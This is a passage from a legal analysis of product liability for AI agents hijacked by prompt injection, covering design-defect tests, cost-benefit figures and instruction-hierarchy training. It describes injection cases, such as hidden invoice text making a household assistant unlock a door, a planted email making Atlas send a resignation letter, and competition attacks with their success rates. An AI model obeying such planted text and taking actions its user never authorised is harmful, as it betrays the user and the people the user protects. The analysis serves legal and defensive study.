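1. An ordinary user expects a household assistant to take orders from the household, and not from a stranger whose text it happens to read.
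2. This assistant unlocked the door because of a stranger's hidden text, so it performed less safely than an ordinary user would expect.
3. A product that performs less safely than that is defective, even if she cannot describe a better design.

Most people would probably agree about what users expect of an agent, because they would expect the same of a human assistant. A human bookkeeper, for example, would not unlock a client's front door because a line in an invoice told her to. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who is helping to draft principles on AI liability for the American Law Institute, suggests that people dealing with an agent that replaces human labour might assume it will act as a reasonable person would. A court could then judge the agent's behaviour without understanding the model, just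 as it judges people without examining their brains. Geistfeld was discussing reasonable care and offered the idea only as a plausible starting point, but it gives the owner a useful standard.

But the owner's claim is stronger if she says only that no ordinary user expects invisible text in a bill to open the front door. A broader claim, that users don't expect an assistant to act on what strangers write, would be weaker because people often want it to. If a plumber's email asks the family to leave the side gate open on Tuesday, the owner may be pleased to find that the assistant has dealt with it. An agent that never acted on an outsider's request would be of little use to her.

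A plaintiff also can't say that users expect the agent to resist every attack. Sellers compare prompt injection to the scams that target people, and users know that sensible people sometimes fall for scams. A single line of white text that tells the agent to open the lock is a little like the car that explodes at a stoplight. An attack that a specialist has refined over hundreds of attempts is more like the collision in *Soule*, because jurors can't judge from experience how well an agent should withstand it. They may need an expert to explain how sophisticated the attack was, and a judge could take that as a sign that the test doesn't apply.

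### Whether agents are too new and too complicated

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) strongly supports the seller. Mallory Harcourt's Tesla Model X, unlike most cars, had no start button. She had owned it for four days when she left the key fob inside and the doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, pressed the brake, shifted into drive and hit the accelerator. The car pinned Harcourt against a wall and fractured her leg and pelvis.

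Harcourt relied only on the consumer-expectations test and gave up the risk-benefit test. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective but ended the case without letting the jury decide, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that decision. In its reading of earlier cases, ordinary consumers form minimum safety assumptions about common safety features in common circumstances, such as a grab bar on a city bus, and about extreme failures, such as an exploding car. A toddler's misuse of an unusual car fit neither category. The court accepted that Americans may well expect two-year-olds to be unable to drive, but that did not help Harcourt. Hardly anyone expects a product to injure them, so if surprise were enough, every product that hurt somebody would be defective.

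The household assistant has the same problems. It is a new kind of product with many safeguards that its users do not understand, and few users have ever seen an injection. An attacker was also involved, which makes the event look less like a car exploding on its own. But the owner did not misuse the assistant when she asked it to pay her bills, since that is one of its intended uses.

She could also be more specific than Harcourt was. When the trial judge asked which feature of the car had disappointed consumers, Harcourt's lawyer said that the missing start button was a matter for the risk-benefit test. The owner can point to an agent that opens a front door in response to an unknown sender's message, without asking anybody, and jurors know what locks are for. But the more she has to explain about tools, permissions and contexts, the more the agent resembles the complicated safety system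 on which Harcourt's claim failed.

An older California case, *Akers v. Kelly* (1985), helps her more. A worker was injured when a dockboard, a spring-loaded plate that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck, flew apart several hours after a forklift struck it. The court let jurors apply the expectations test even if they had never seen a dockboard. It reasoned that some accidents are so bizarre that an average juror might think: "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." The California Supreme Court discussed this decision in *Soule* before confining the test to everyday experience, so *Akers* may carry less weight now. But an agent opening a front door because of a bill is bizarre in much the same way.

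Growing familiarity with AI agents may help later claimants more than any precedent. In 1995, a California court considered airbags common enough for drivers to have expectations about them, though another court refused to apply the test to an airbag four years later. If household agents become as familiar as airbags, a claim that would fail today could succeed in a few years.

If the court lets the owner use the consumer-expectations test, she need not describe a better design. But a court may be reluctant to allow that test in a hacking case. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* assumes that, under both negligence and strict liability, courts will weigh how foreseeable an attack was against the cost of less vulnerable technology. That describes the risk-utility test, and Harcourt's loss is a good reason for the owner to plead it as well.

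### What sellers tell the public

The seller may argue that an ordinary consumer already knows about the danger. It could cite *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the December post in which OpenAI admitted that a complete solution was unlikely. The post described an attack that OpenAI had found in its own testing of Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. A planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

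The business magazine Fortune brought the news to a wider audience the next day in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025). Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, told the magazine that one could even call the weakness "a feature, not a bug", and doubted that such browsers were yet a good trade-off for everyday users. If the risk of hijacking is public knowledge, the seller will argue that it is like the danger of sugar to diabetics, and that an agent that gets hijacked is no more dangerous than people expect.

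This stretches comment i, under which only knowledge common to the community counts. People learn about sugar as children, but many who buy an assistant to pay their bills will never read a security post or a business magazine. *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985) supports the owner. A woman fell seriously ill in 1980 with toxic shock syndrome, which her doctors later attributed to tampons. Medical evidence of the link was growing at the time, but the public did not generally know about it, and the court held that she "had every right to expect" that the product would not make her seriously ill. By the same reasoning, the owner's argument will weaken as prompt injection becomes better known.

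Sellers also raise expectations. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it wants people to be able to trust its agent "the way you'd trust a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend." A claimant's lawyer would show the jury that sentence, because nobody expects such a colleague to submit their resignation for them because of an email. But OpenAI was describing a goal, in a post that also explained the danger, so the sentence is weaker evidence than an advertisement promising that an agent is already safe. A seller that advertised its household assistant as able to handle the inbox on its own would find it harder to argue that customers expected it to be hijacked.

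OpenAI also advised users to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." The owner's request to go through her inbox and pay whatever was due is similar. A seller that had given such advice would say that she ignored it. She could answer that companies warn only against things they think someone might do, so her request was a foreseeable use, which is all the test requires.

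If public admissions automatically lowered expectations, a company could reduce its liability by announcing a flaw instead of fixing it. The California Supreme Court refused in *Barker* to let "the low esteem in which the public might hold a dangerous product" reduce a manufacturer's responsibility, but it did so by giving claimants the risk-benefit test as an alternative. If the danger really is common knowledge, the owner will probably lose on the consumer-expectations test and have to rely on the risk-benefit test.

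### Whether obeying an injection is a malfunction

Zenity's researcher said of the Comet attack that the browser was operating as intended. An argument in Geistfeld's article *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* suggests that this could still be a malfunction. The article is posted on *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the American Law Institute's web page for the drafting project.

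Geistfeld starts from the Third Restatement, which in his account treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If it does and the passenger still gets hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned. AI developers tend to express safety measures as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from the developer's intention, even if the system ran exactly as designed and no amount of care could have prevented the crash.

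The same reasoning covers prompt injection. OpenAI trains its agents to ignore an attacker's instructions, so each successful injection is an outcome the company tried to prevent. On this view, the household assistant malfunctioned when it opened the door, and the owner can revive her argument that it departed from its intended design. That argument looked weak when "design" meant only the model and its software.

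Geistfeld thinks this result is a mistake. He calls it a "perfection tax" because a developer would be strictly liable whenever a safety measure failed, however well designed it was. By the same logic, a company that never tried to stop injections might be better off, because a successful injection would not depart from what the company intended.

He proposes returning to what he regards as the original meaning of section 402A, a kind of warranty, imposed by tort law, against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. A court would then judge the product by how it performed instead of by the developer's plan or intentions. An agent running as designed could still malfunction, but only if it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned of an inherent danger do not expect the product to be entirely free of it, so a single successful injection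 would not necessarily be a malfunction.

Under Geistfeld's approach, opening the door to a burglar looks like a malfunction if the seller gave no warning, or only a vague one that the assistant can make mistakes. A prominent warning that hidden text in an email could make the assistant unlock the house would weaken the owner's case, although a warning may not excuse a design the seller could easily have made safer. The owner could reply that the danger was not inherent because the seller could have kept the lock out of the agent's reach, but she would then have to compare designs, which she chose this test to avoid.

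Geistfeld's article does not state the Institute's position. The Institute's principles were still in draft in mid-2026, and Geistfeld expected the project to take about a decade. Courts may cite early drafts, though. The project is limited to bodily injury and property damage, so it would not help the family recover the stolen money in version A. Ramakrishnan, Geistfeld's fellow drafter, uses a related idea of malfunction in negligence law.

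### A developer, a shopper and a guest

A professional developer's claim would probably be weaker than the household owner's. Suppose he asks a coding agent to update some software, and hidden text in the documentation makes it erase his disk. He may still be able to use the test even though the general public doesn't use coding agents. In a footnote to *Soule*, the California Supreme Court suggested that a specialised product might be defective if it falls below the minimum expectations that its actual users widely share, and that experts may testify about what those users expect. But expert testimony could hurt him, since many developers know about prompt injection.

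The seller might also cite the California Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), which concerned an air-conditioning technician exposed to noxious gas. The court adopted the rule that a manufacturer need not warn trained users about dangers they should already recognise. The rule concerns warnings, but a seller could use similar reasoning to argue that a developer should have expected the danger. The developer's best reply is that even people who know about injection do not expect a page of documentation to make an agent erase a disk.

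A shopping agent is easier for ordinary jurors to judge. Suppose a parent asks one to find a child's car seat. Hidden text on a shop's page makes the agent buy a model that its manufacturer has recalled, and the seat fails in a crash. Consumers know that shops promote some goods more than others, and an agent misled by a flattering description has made a mistake that ordinary shoppers make. Obeying a hidden command to buy a particular seat is different, because the parent expects the agent to be shopping for her.

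The seller's own statements could strengthen the parent's claim. OpenAI tells users that its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase. If a seller says this and its agent buys the seat without asking, the product has failed to meet an expectation that the seller created. If the agent did ask and the parent approved, the seller will argue that she got what she agreed to. But most hijacked purchases will cause only financial loss, and the economic loss rule will usually defeat those claims, even if the buyer's expectations were reasonable.

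A guest injured by the intruder in version C may not know the house has an agent. Section 402A, reproduced in Cantu's *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, covers harm to "the ultimate user or consumer", and the guest is neither. But courts have extended it. In *Embs v. Pepsi-Cola Bottling* (1975), reprinted in part by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a shopper was hurt when soda bottles she had not touched exploded near her. Kentucky's highest court held that section 402A also protects bystanders whose injuries are reasonably foreseeable. A dissenting judge objected that a seller's liability is based on a warranty to the user or consumer.

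The guest has no expectations of the assistant, so a court would presumably apply those of an ordinary owner. This usually helps the guest, since ordinary owners expect their front doors to stay locked. But if the seller's warnings lower the owner's expectations, they also lower the standard that protects a guest who never saw them. That is hard to justify, because the guest, unlike someone who buys sugar, did not choose the risk. A judge could avoid this problem by following *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), the bus case, in which the California Supreme Court treated the ordinary consumer as a representative of the general public. The jury could then consider what people in general expect of a locked front door, and a warning in the owner's subscription terms would do little to protect the seller from the guest's claim.

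## The risk-utility test and the need for a reasonable alternative design

The owner of the household assistant may well lose under the consumer-expectations test, so she will also want to argue that the seller should have built the assistant differently. Under the risk-utility test, jurors compare the product as sold with a safer version the seller could have sold. She doesn't have to prove what ordinary people expect of an agent, but she usually has to name a specific change and show that it would have worked and that its benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks.

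### The rule and its factors

Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, the owner must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative can be a design that only a business earlier in the chain of distribution could have adopted. A deployer that builds a household assistant on another company's model can therefore be liable even if only the model's developer could have made the change.

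Many courts use a list of factors, which the law professor John Wade published in 1973 and which McWilliams (2014), in *An overview of the legal standard regarding product liability design defect claims*, calls highly influential. Wade's seven factors are:

- how useful the product is to its user and to the public
- how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would be
- whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
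- whether the manufacturer could remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive
- whether users could avoid the danger by taking care
- whether users are likely to know about the danger
- whether the manufacturer could spread the loss through its prices or insurance

Several of these factors favour the owner, who cannot see white text on a white page, however careful she is. But a jury could misapply the list. An assistant that saves a family several hours a month is very useful, and an occasional theft may look minor by comparison. The owner, however, argues that the assistant should have asked her before unlocking the door, not that it should be banned. The hours it saves are therefore relevant only if answering would have used some of them up.

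McWilliams describes a trend from weighing a product's total risks and benefits to weighing only those of the disputed safety feature. Twerski and Henderson call this narrower comparison "marginal" and consider it the only acceptable one. They think Wade was "simply wrong" to treat a safer alternative as one factor among several, because without an alternative the jury has nothing to compare the product with.

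Under the Restatement's commentary, jurors may still consider many factors, including warnings, how a design change would affect the product's cost and performance, and expectations the seller created through advertising. A promise that the assistant is trustworthy may therefore help the owner under the risk-utility test, even if it was not enough to win under the consumer-expectations test.

### The Hand formula

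The reasoning behind section 2(b) comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its pier. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

B < P × L

Few precautions stop every accident, so the formula has to be read at the margin. The extra cost of the safer design goes on one side, and the expected harm that it would actually prevent goes on the other:

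extra cost of the safer design < (P without it − P with it) × L

Leaving out a safer design fails the test if the burden of adopting it would have been smaller than the expected harm it would have prevented. That burden includes any annoyance, delay or lost usefulness, as well as the money the seller would have spent.

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) expects courts to treat most harmful AI outputs as design defects and to judge them by risk and utility. But he thinks the Hand formula will be hard to apply, since outsiders often cannot tell whether a harm came from poor development or from the errors that even a good system makes. With prompt injection, it helps to split the formula's probability of harm (P) into how often somebody plants an instruction where the agent will read it and how often the agent then follows it. Researchers know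 far more about how often agents follow planted instructions than about how often people plant them.

### What attackers achieved in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a red-teaming competition, in which people attacked AI agents to expose their weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan ran it on its own platform, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

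In each scenario, a user had given the agent a harmless task, such as checking for urgent emails. The participant tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action by writing text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. Some scenarios involved home automation. In one attack that the paper reprints, the participant ordered the agent to activate a garage door before pursuing any other goal and threatened it with termination if it refused.

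Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to this kind of single-step attack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. A criminal who sends out doctored invoices doesn't know what the owner has asked her assistant to do or what her door lock is called in its software.

In other respects, the figures may be too low for a court's purposes. An attack generally counted as successful only if it caused the harmful action and stayed hidden from the user, but a family that notices a theft at once has still lost its money. Regardless of concealment, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16%. The rates also include every failed attempt, whereas a criminal can reuse the text that works. When the researchers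 reran attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The 44 attacks in their sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. A seller therefore could not safely assume that a practised attacker would succeed at most 0.5% of the time.

Even a 0.5% success rate can be serious when the attacker has many chances. If 200 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are correlated, because a text that fools one copy of an assistant will often fool the next. There may therefore be no victims one month and dozens the next, but the average, which the Hand formula uses, remains one success in 200 attempts.

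The competition also helps the owner prove that the attack was foreseeable, because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors. Those companies could hardly claim that they didn't foresee the danger. But the competition's models date from 2025, and the court would need figures for the version in the owner's house.

### Version A in dollars

The calculation is simplest for Version A, in which the agent pays a stranger. The figures are invented. Suppose that strangers plant two payment instructions a year where a typical user's assistant will read them, that the assistant obeys 0.5% of them, and that each success costs the family $400. The expected loss is 2 × 0.005 × $400, or $4 per user a year.

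Now suppose that the seller could have added a confirmation gate, a point at which the assistant must get the owner's approval before it pays. The gate would stop 80% of the successful attacks and use up $1 of her time a year. The result depends on how common the attacks are:

| Invented figures, per user per year | 2 planted instructions | 0.2 planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the gate | $4.00 | $0.40 |
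| Loss the gate would prevent | $3.20 | $0.32 |
| Cost of the gate | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Design without the gate | Fails the test | Passes the test |

The gate is worth having if a user can expect more than about 0.63 planted instructions a year, or one every 19 months. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often they occur. The seller is best placed to estimate this from its own records, so the owner's lawyer would ask for those early in the case.

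If the evidence remains poor, the burden of proof may decide the outcome. Most states put it on the claimant, but under California's *Barker* rule the manufacturer must show that its design's benefits outweigh its risks. Even where the owner has the burden, she doesn't need figures as exact as those in the table. Twerski and Henderson quote a federal court in Virginia, which pointed out that the Restatement does not require a claimant to establish costs and benefits "with particularity", because much of the data is out of her reach.

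The result also depends on the other figures. If the assistant ran on a model that obeyed 8.5% of planted instructions, the gate would prevent $5.44 of loss a year even at the lower frequency, and a design without it would fail the test. But the $1 cost represents only two minutes a year of the owner's time, valued at $30 an hour. If the assistant asked for approval once a week and each answer took ten seconds, the cost would be more than $4, and the seller would win even at the higher frequency. A jury would therefore need to know how often the gate would interrupt the owner as well as how many attacks it would stop.

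Bodily injury changes the balance sharply. If version C causes an injury valued at $500,000, a gate on the front door that costs $1 per user is worth adding if it prevents one such injury a year among 500,000 users. The injured person could also recover that loss, whereas the economic loss rule would probably defeat a product liability claim for the stolen $400. Herbosch notes that a company may skip a precaution if it expects liability to cost less. For version A, expected product liability costs are close to zero in most states, so the seller has little legal reason to add a gate that would save its customers three times what it costs them.

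### What counts as an alternative design

A claimant can't win just by listing possible improvements to a design. In *Kondash v. Kia* (2026), a car's panoramic sunroof shattered, and the owner said it had exploded spontaneously. He criticised its material, thickness and shape without saying which had caused the failure. *Court Shatters Claims Involving Exploding Sunroof* (Senese, Zuidema and Block, 2026) reports that a federal court in Ohio called his criticisms a "grab bag" and ruled for Kia without a trial. The owner of the household assistant should likewise pick one or two changes and connect each to the door's opening.

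Kondash also pointed to cars without panoramic sunroofs. The court replied that those were "different products", not safer designs of a panoramic sunroof. In *Rose v. Brown & Williamson* (2008), New York's courts similarly refused to treat light cigarettes as an alternative design for regular ones.

These decisions are a problem for an owner who argues only that the assistant should not have controlled the lock. The seller will answer that she is describing an assistant without a door feature, which is like a car without a sunroof. It may add that customers buy an agent because it acts without asking, so even a confirmation gate would make it a different product. She has a good reply to the second point, since a household assistant that asks about the front door can still do everything else on its own. On the first, she could propose a door feature that works differently, such as one that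 opens the door only after a family member enters a code. Comet is a helpful practical example because it was still recognisably the same browser after Perplexity restricted its access to local files.

The alternative must also have been feasible, including economically, when the seller distributed the product. Texas courts have thrown out claims because the claimant's expert never assessed what the safer design would cost or what new risks it would bring. The easiest proof is a product already on the market. The Restatement's commentary accepts that such a product can serve as the alternative if it does much the same job at lower risk and similar cost. In *Buonanno v. Colmar Belting* (1999), which Twerski and Henderson discuss, a worker's arm went into a conveyor system, and the maker of the pulley had been producing a better-guarded one for other customers. The Rhode Island Supreme Court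 held that this evidence could take his claim past summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial.

A deployer that chose an easily fooled model might face a similar argument, because it could have bought one of the models that were fooled least often in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a model's general ability and its vulnerability, so a safer model need not have been less capable. However, they warn against using their rates to measure security in real use, partly because participants did not spread their efforts evenly.

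A later patch can also help prove that a safer design was feasible. In federal court, a claimant can use a fix the seller made after the injury for this purpose if the seller disputes feasibility, but she cannot use it to prove that the old design was defective.

The alternative design must also protect against the injury that happened. In *Dancy v. Hyster* (1997), a lift truck overturned and crushed its driver's foot. His expert suggested a mesh guard, but the court rejected that evidence as unreliable. Without it, the driver could not prove that a guard would have withstood the fall, so he lost the case.

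Software is easier to test than a falling truck. The owner's expert can add the proposed gate or restriction to a copy of the assistant and feed it the same invoice. The expert should run this test many times with and without the change, because one blocked attack would prove little. Many attacks that succeeded in the competition failed when the researchers repeated them against the same model with no added protection. The tests require the version of the model that the family was using, which the seller may have withdrawn.

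Finally, the safer design must not introduce equal or greater dangers. In *Mikolajczyk v. Ford* (2008), a drunk driver hit James Mikolajczyk's car from behind at high speed, the driver's seat collapsed backwards, and Mikolajczyk suffered a fatal head injury. Ford presented evidence that a stiffer seat might have saved him but would have hurt more people in slower collisions, which are far more common. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury to weigh such evidence. The maker of the household assistant could argue that a lock the agent can't open might leave a child or an ambulance crew outside. That is a real risk, but a family with a key or a door code can deal with it more easily than with an intruder.

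The owner may not need an expert to prove every part of a reasonable alternative design. The Restatement gives the example of a soft toy with hard plastic buttons that a small child can pull off and choke on. A jury can see that the maker could have attached the buttons more securely. Jurors who use phones and banking apps may find it just as obvious that software can require the user's confirmation before doing something irreversible.

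### Where a claimant can manage without one

Clune counts sixteen jurisdictions, including Georgia, Michigan, Ohio and Texas, that use the risk-utility test and require an alternative design. Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota, Utah and Virginia also require one, even though their juries receive instructions about consumer expectations.

Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Vermont keep the older consumer-expectations test and do not require an alternative design. New Hampshire uses the risk-utility test but does not require one either. In Alaska, Hawaii, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Washington, a claimant can avoid the need for an alternative design by relying on consumer expectations alone. A claimant in California, Arizona, Colorado or Florida can do the same if the case is simple enough for that test.

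Those who reject the requirement of a reasonable alternative design consider it unfair to injured people. Nebraska's highest court thought it would force claimants to answer a manufacturer's defence before the manufacturer had raised it. Academic critics were harsher, and one, according to the law firm Bradley (2014), accused the American Law Institute of desecrating the legacy of Roger Traynor, the California judge who did most to create strict product liability.

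Twerski and Henderson think claimants need an alternative almost everywhere in practice. They base this on their 2009 survey, in which they found no ordinary design case in a risk-utility state, including New Hampshire, where a claimant had reached a jury without evidence of a safer alternative. They count Rhode Island among the states that follow their rule because of the pulley case, but Clune counts it among those that don't. Clune, who defends the consumer-expectations test, cites a later survey by Twerski, which found that claimants in the states with the pure test almost always offered an alternative anyway. The owner would therefore be unwise to go to trial without evidence of a safer alternative, wherever she lives.

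The Third Restatement has its own exception for designs that defeat their evident purpose. Under section 3, a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and this one was not solely the result of other causes. If the wings fall off a new aircraft in normal flight, for example, the plaintiff does not have to propose a better design. The owner could rely on this exception, but Kondash lost a similar argument because Kia had evidence that road debris might have cracked his sunroof earlier. The assistant's seller could blame a more obvious outside cause, the attacker, but it would have to persuade the court that the attacker was the only cause.

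Condemning a whole category of products is much harder. Alcohol does enormous harm, but whisky can't be made safer by removing the alcohol, because it would no longer be whisky, and courts leave it to legislatures to decide whether people may buy such products. The Restatement makes a narrow exception for products so dangerous and of so little use that nobody should sell them, such as an exploding cigar. Twerski and Henderson say they included it under pressure from critics, and that no court had relied on it by 2009. Iowa's highest court refused to apply it to a trampoline in *Parish v. Jumpking* (2006). In an earlier case, a dissenting federal appeals judge would have considered it for bullets designed to expose sharp claws on impact.

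An assistant that pays bills is far more useful than an exploding cigar, so a claim that nobody should sell AI agents would almost certainly fail. If the owner argues only that no language model can be trusted, she is challenging the whole product category. She also has to say what the seller should have built around the model.

### The defence that no complete fix exists

The law of design defect rarely requires a seller to eliminate a risk. This matters because the seller of an AI agent will say, perhaps correctly, that nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia considered whether an alternative design must eliminate the risk in *Shears v. Ethicon, Inc.* (2024). Judith Shears had received a mesh implant for incontinence, and part of it eroded into her bladder. Her expert was ready to testify that two other materials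 carried a far lower risk of this. The trial judge excluded the testimony because the state's model jury instructions called for an alternative that "eliminated the risk", and the expert had said only that the other materials were safer.

West Virginia's highest court held that the model instruction was wrong. A claimant there must prove that a feasible alternative would have "substantially reduced" the risk of the specific injury. The court thought that "safer" alone was too vague, since a product can be safer than a defective one and still be defective, and that a duty to show complete prevention would be too harsh. It found that states differ on the point:

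- Kentucky and New York refer to a safer design.
- Iowa, New Jersey and the Third Restatement accept a design that would have reduced the harm.
- Texas requires a substantial reduction in the risk, as West Virginia now does.
- Louisiana and Ohio require a design that would have prevented the harm.

A gate that stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed should satisfy the first three versions. It could also satisfy the last one, because a civil claimant only has to prove that something is more likely than not, and a gate with that record would probably have stopped the attack in question.

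A filter that catches 30% of attacks is a harder case because, although it may be cheap enough to pass the Hand formula easily, the owner could not show that it would probably have prevented her injury. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice law. When a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a 30% chance of recovery, some courts award 30% of the damages. On that basis, the victim of a $500,000 injury would receive $150,000. Courts have not yet applied this idea to AI. Without it, a seller could escape liability for leaving out any number of cheap, partial defences, because each one alone would probably have failed to prevent the attack. A claimant might avoid this problem by proposing several of these defences together as a single design.

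The seller may also rely on the state of the art, meaning what was technically possible when it sold the product. *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* (2012) argues that a defendant should win if the claimant's alternative was beyond the state of the art at that time. Under New Jersey's model jury charge, this defence ends the case if the manufacturer proves it. If the manufacturer does not prove it, the jury must still decide whether the alternative was reasonable. In *Church v. Wesson*, a 1989 West Virginia case, a worker was hit by a piece of a broken wrench. His expert said that the maker should have forged the wrench instead of welding it, but the claim failed because nobody could have forged such a wrench when this one was made.

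The defence that a safer design wasn't feasible at the time of sale is strong against a claim that the seller should have used a model that never follows a stranger's instructions, or a training method that researchers published a year later, but weak against a claim about confirmation or access, because programs have asked users to confirm actions for decades. The seller also can't defend itself simply by saying that its competitors' agents work the same way. In West Virginia, the standard is what a reasonably prudent manufacturer should have done, which may be more than the industry was doing.

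Frequent updates complicate the choice of date for judging a design. A wrench has one date of manufacture, but a seller may replace an assistant's software every few weeks. If each new version counts as a new distribution, as it arguably should, the seller must keep up with the state of the art for as long as it releases new versions. In a small minority of states, courts may even consider knowledge that became available only after the sale. New Mexico's highest court has left open whether its courts may do so.

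The remaining version of the defence relies on comment k to section 402A, which protects products that cannot be made safe for their ordinary use but are valuable enough to sell anyway. Its main example is the old rabies vaccine, which could have severe side effects but was given to people who would otherwise die of the disease. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. An agent's seller could argue that its product is similar, because an assistant that pays bills has to act on what strangers write, which exposes it to hidden commands.

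The comparison with a vaccine fits the model well but not the product built on it. A patient can't take the vaccine without the substance that causes the side effects, but an assistant can read and pay the owner's bills without being able to open her front door by itself. Courts have used comment k mostly for drugs and medical devices, and there is little reason to extend it to a danger that a seller can reduce with ordinary software. Even if a court did extend it, the seller would need to have warned the owner properly, and a line in the terms of service about possible mistakes would hardly be enough.

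### The "architectural defect" proposal

*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) proposes treating a seller's choice of technology as the defect. It begins with an April 2026 case in which a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a poor defendant's appeal and refused to pay him. The lawyer had admitted that CoCounsel, an AI research tool sold by Thomson Reuters, had made up quotations and misdescribed earlier cases. Nobody brought Thomson Reuters into the proceedings.

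Under the proposed "Architectural Defect Doctrine", a company that sells legal AI would be strictly liable for choosing a generative model, which produces text by probability, for high-stakes legal research. This would apply only if a feasible alternative existed that fabricated nothing. A lawyer's failure to check the output could reduce the damages but would not remove the company's liability.

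The idea carries over easily to prompt injection. The owner could argue that a system that can't reliably distinguish a command from an invoice was the wrong choice to control a lock. This argument concerns a decision people made, so it avoids the question of whether anyone "designed" the model's weights.

The new doctrine applies only if a feasible alternative with no failures exists. In that case, the owner can already win under section 2(b), so the doctrine adds little beyond the label "strict". For prompt injection, there is probably no such alternative for the model itself, so the owner would do better under the West Virginia rule, which requires only a substantial reduction in risk.

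The alternative must also be the same kind of product, which is a problem for the proposal. A traditional legal database doesn't invent cases, but it can't write a memo about them either, so a seller would call it a different product. The owner would face the same objection to a bank's standing-order service, which never obeys hidden text in an invoice because it doesn't read invoices.

She might do better to propose an assistant in which the model reads the bill and prepares the payment, while ordinary software checks whether the payee is on a list she has approved. The family would have the same assistant with one extra step. Hidden text could still make the model pay an approved plumber twice, so this design is not free of failures and would not meet the doctrine's condition, but it could meet section 2(b).

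Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, make the more modest suggestion that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it took enough care. The owner could then put the seller's choices before a jury without proving that a perfect system was available.

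## Training and filtering as an alternative design

The owner of the household assistant has to name a change that would have made it safer, and the most direct is to make it harder to fool. The seller could have trained the model to ignore strangers' commands, or put a filter in front of it to catch them. The assistant could still pay bills and unlock the door, so the seller could hardly call it a different product. The owner will have difficulty proving that the change would have stopped the invoice that got through.

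### Teaching a model to rank its instructions

In April 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced a training method called the instruction hierarchy (Wallace, Xiao et al., *The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024). They compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full access to the system. They proposed ranking text by its source, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and finally text that arrives through tools, such as a web page or an email.

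The model should follow a low-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't continue without following it. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish if a customer asks, but not to sell a car for a dollar.

The model learns this from two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions are compatible. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, place the parts at different ranks, and train the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with higher-ranked text, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

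For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues had a second model plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the model they wanted to protect. They then trained the protected model to give the answer that was correct before the instructions were added. With a doctored invoice, the model would learn to pay the plumber and do nothing else.

Wallace and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version trained without these examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% against kinds of attack they had left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well, so a seller can't get the same protection by adding a paragraph of instructions. But the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues warned that their models were "likely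 still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks."

The first version of the training simplified the task by treating every instruction in a web page or other tool output as one to ignore. An assistant that fully learned this rule would also ignore legitimate requests, such as a plumber's request to leave the side gate open on Tuesday.

AI providers now train their models to rank instructions, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026). *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a hierarchy with five levels, compared with three or four in earlier published methods. Its training method penalises more serious violations more heavily.

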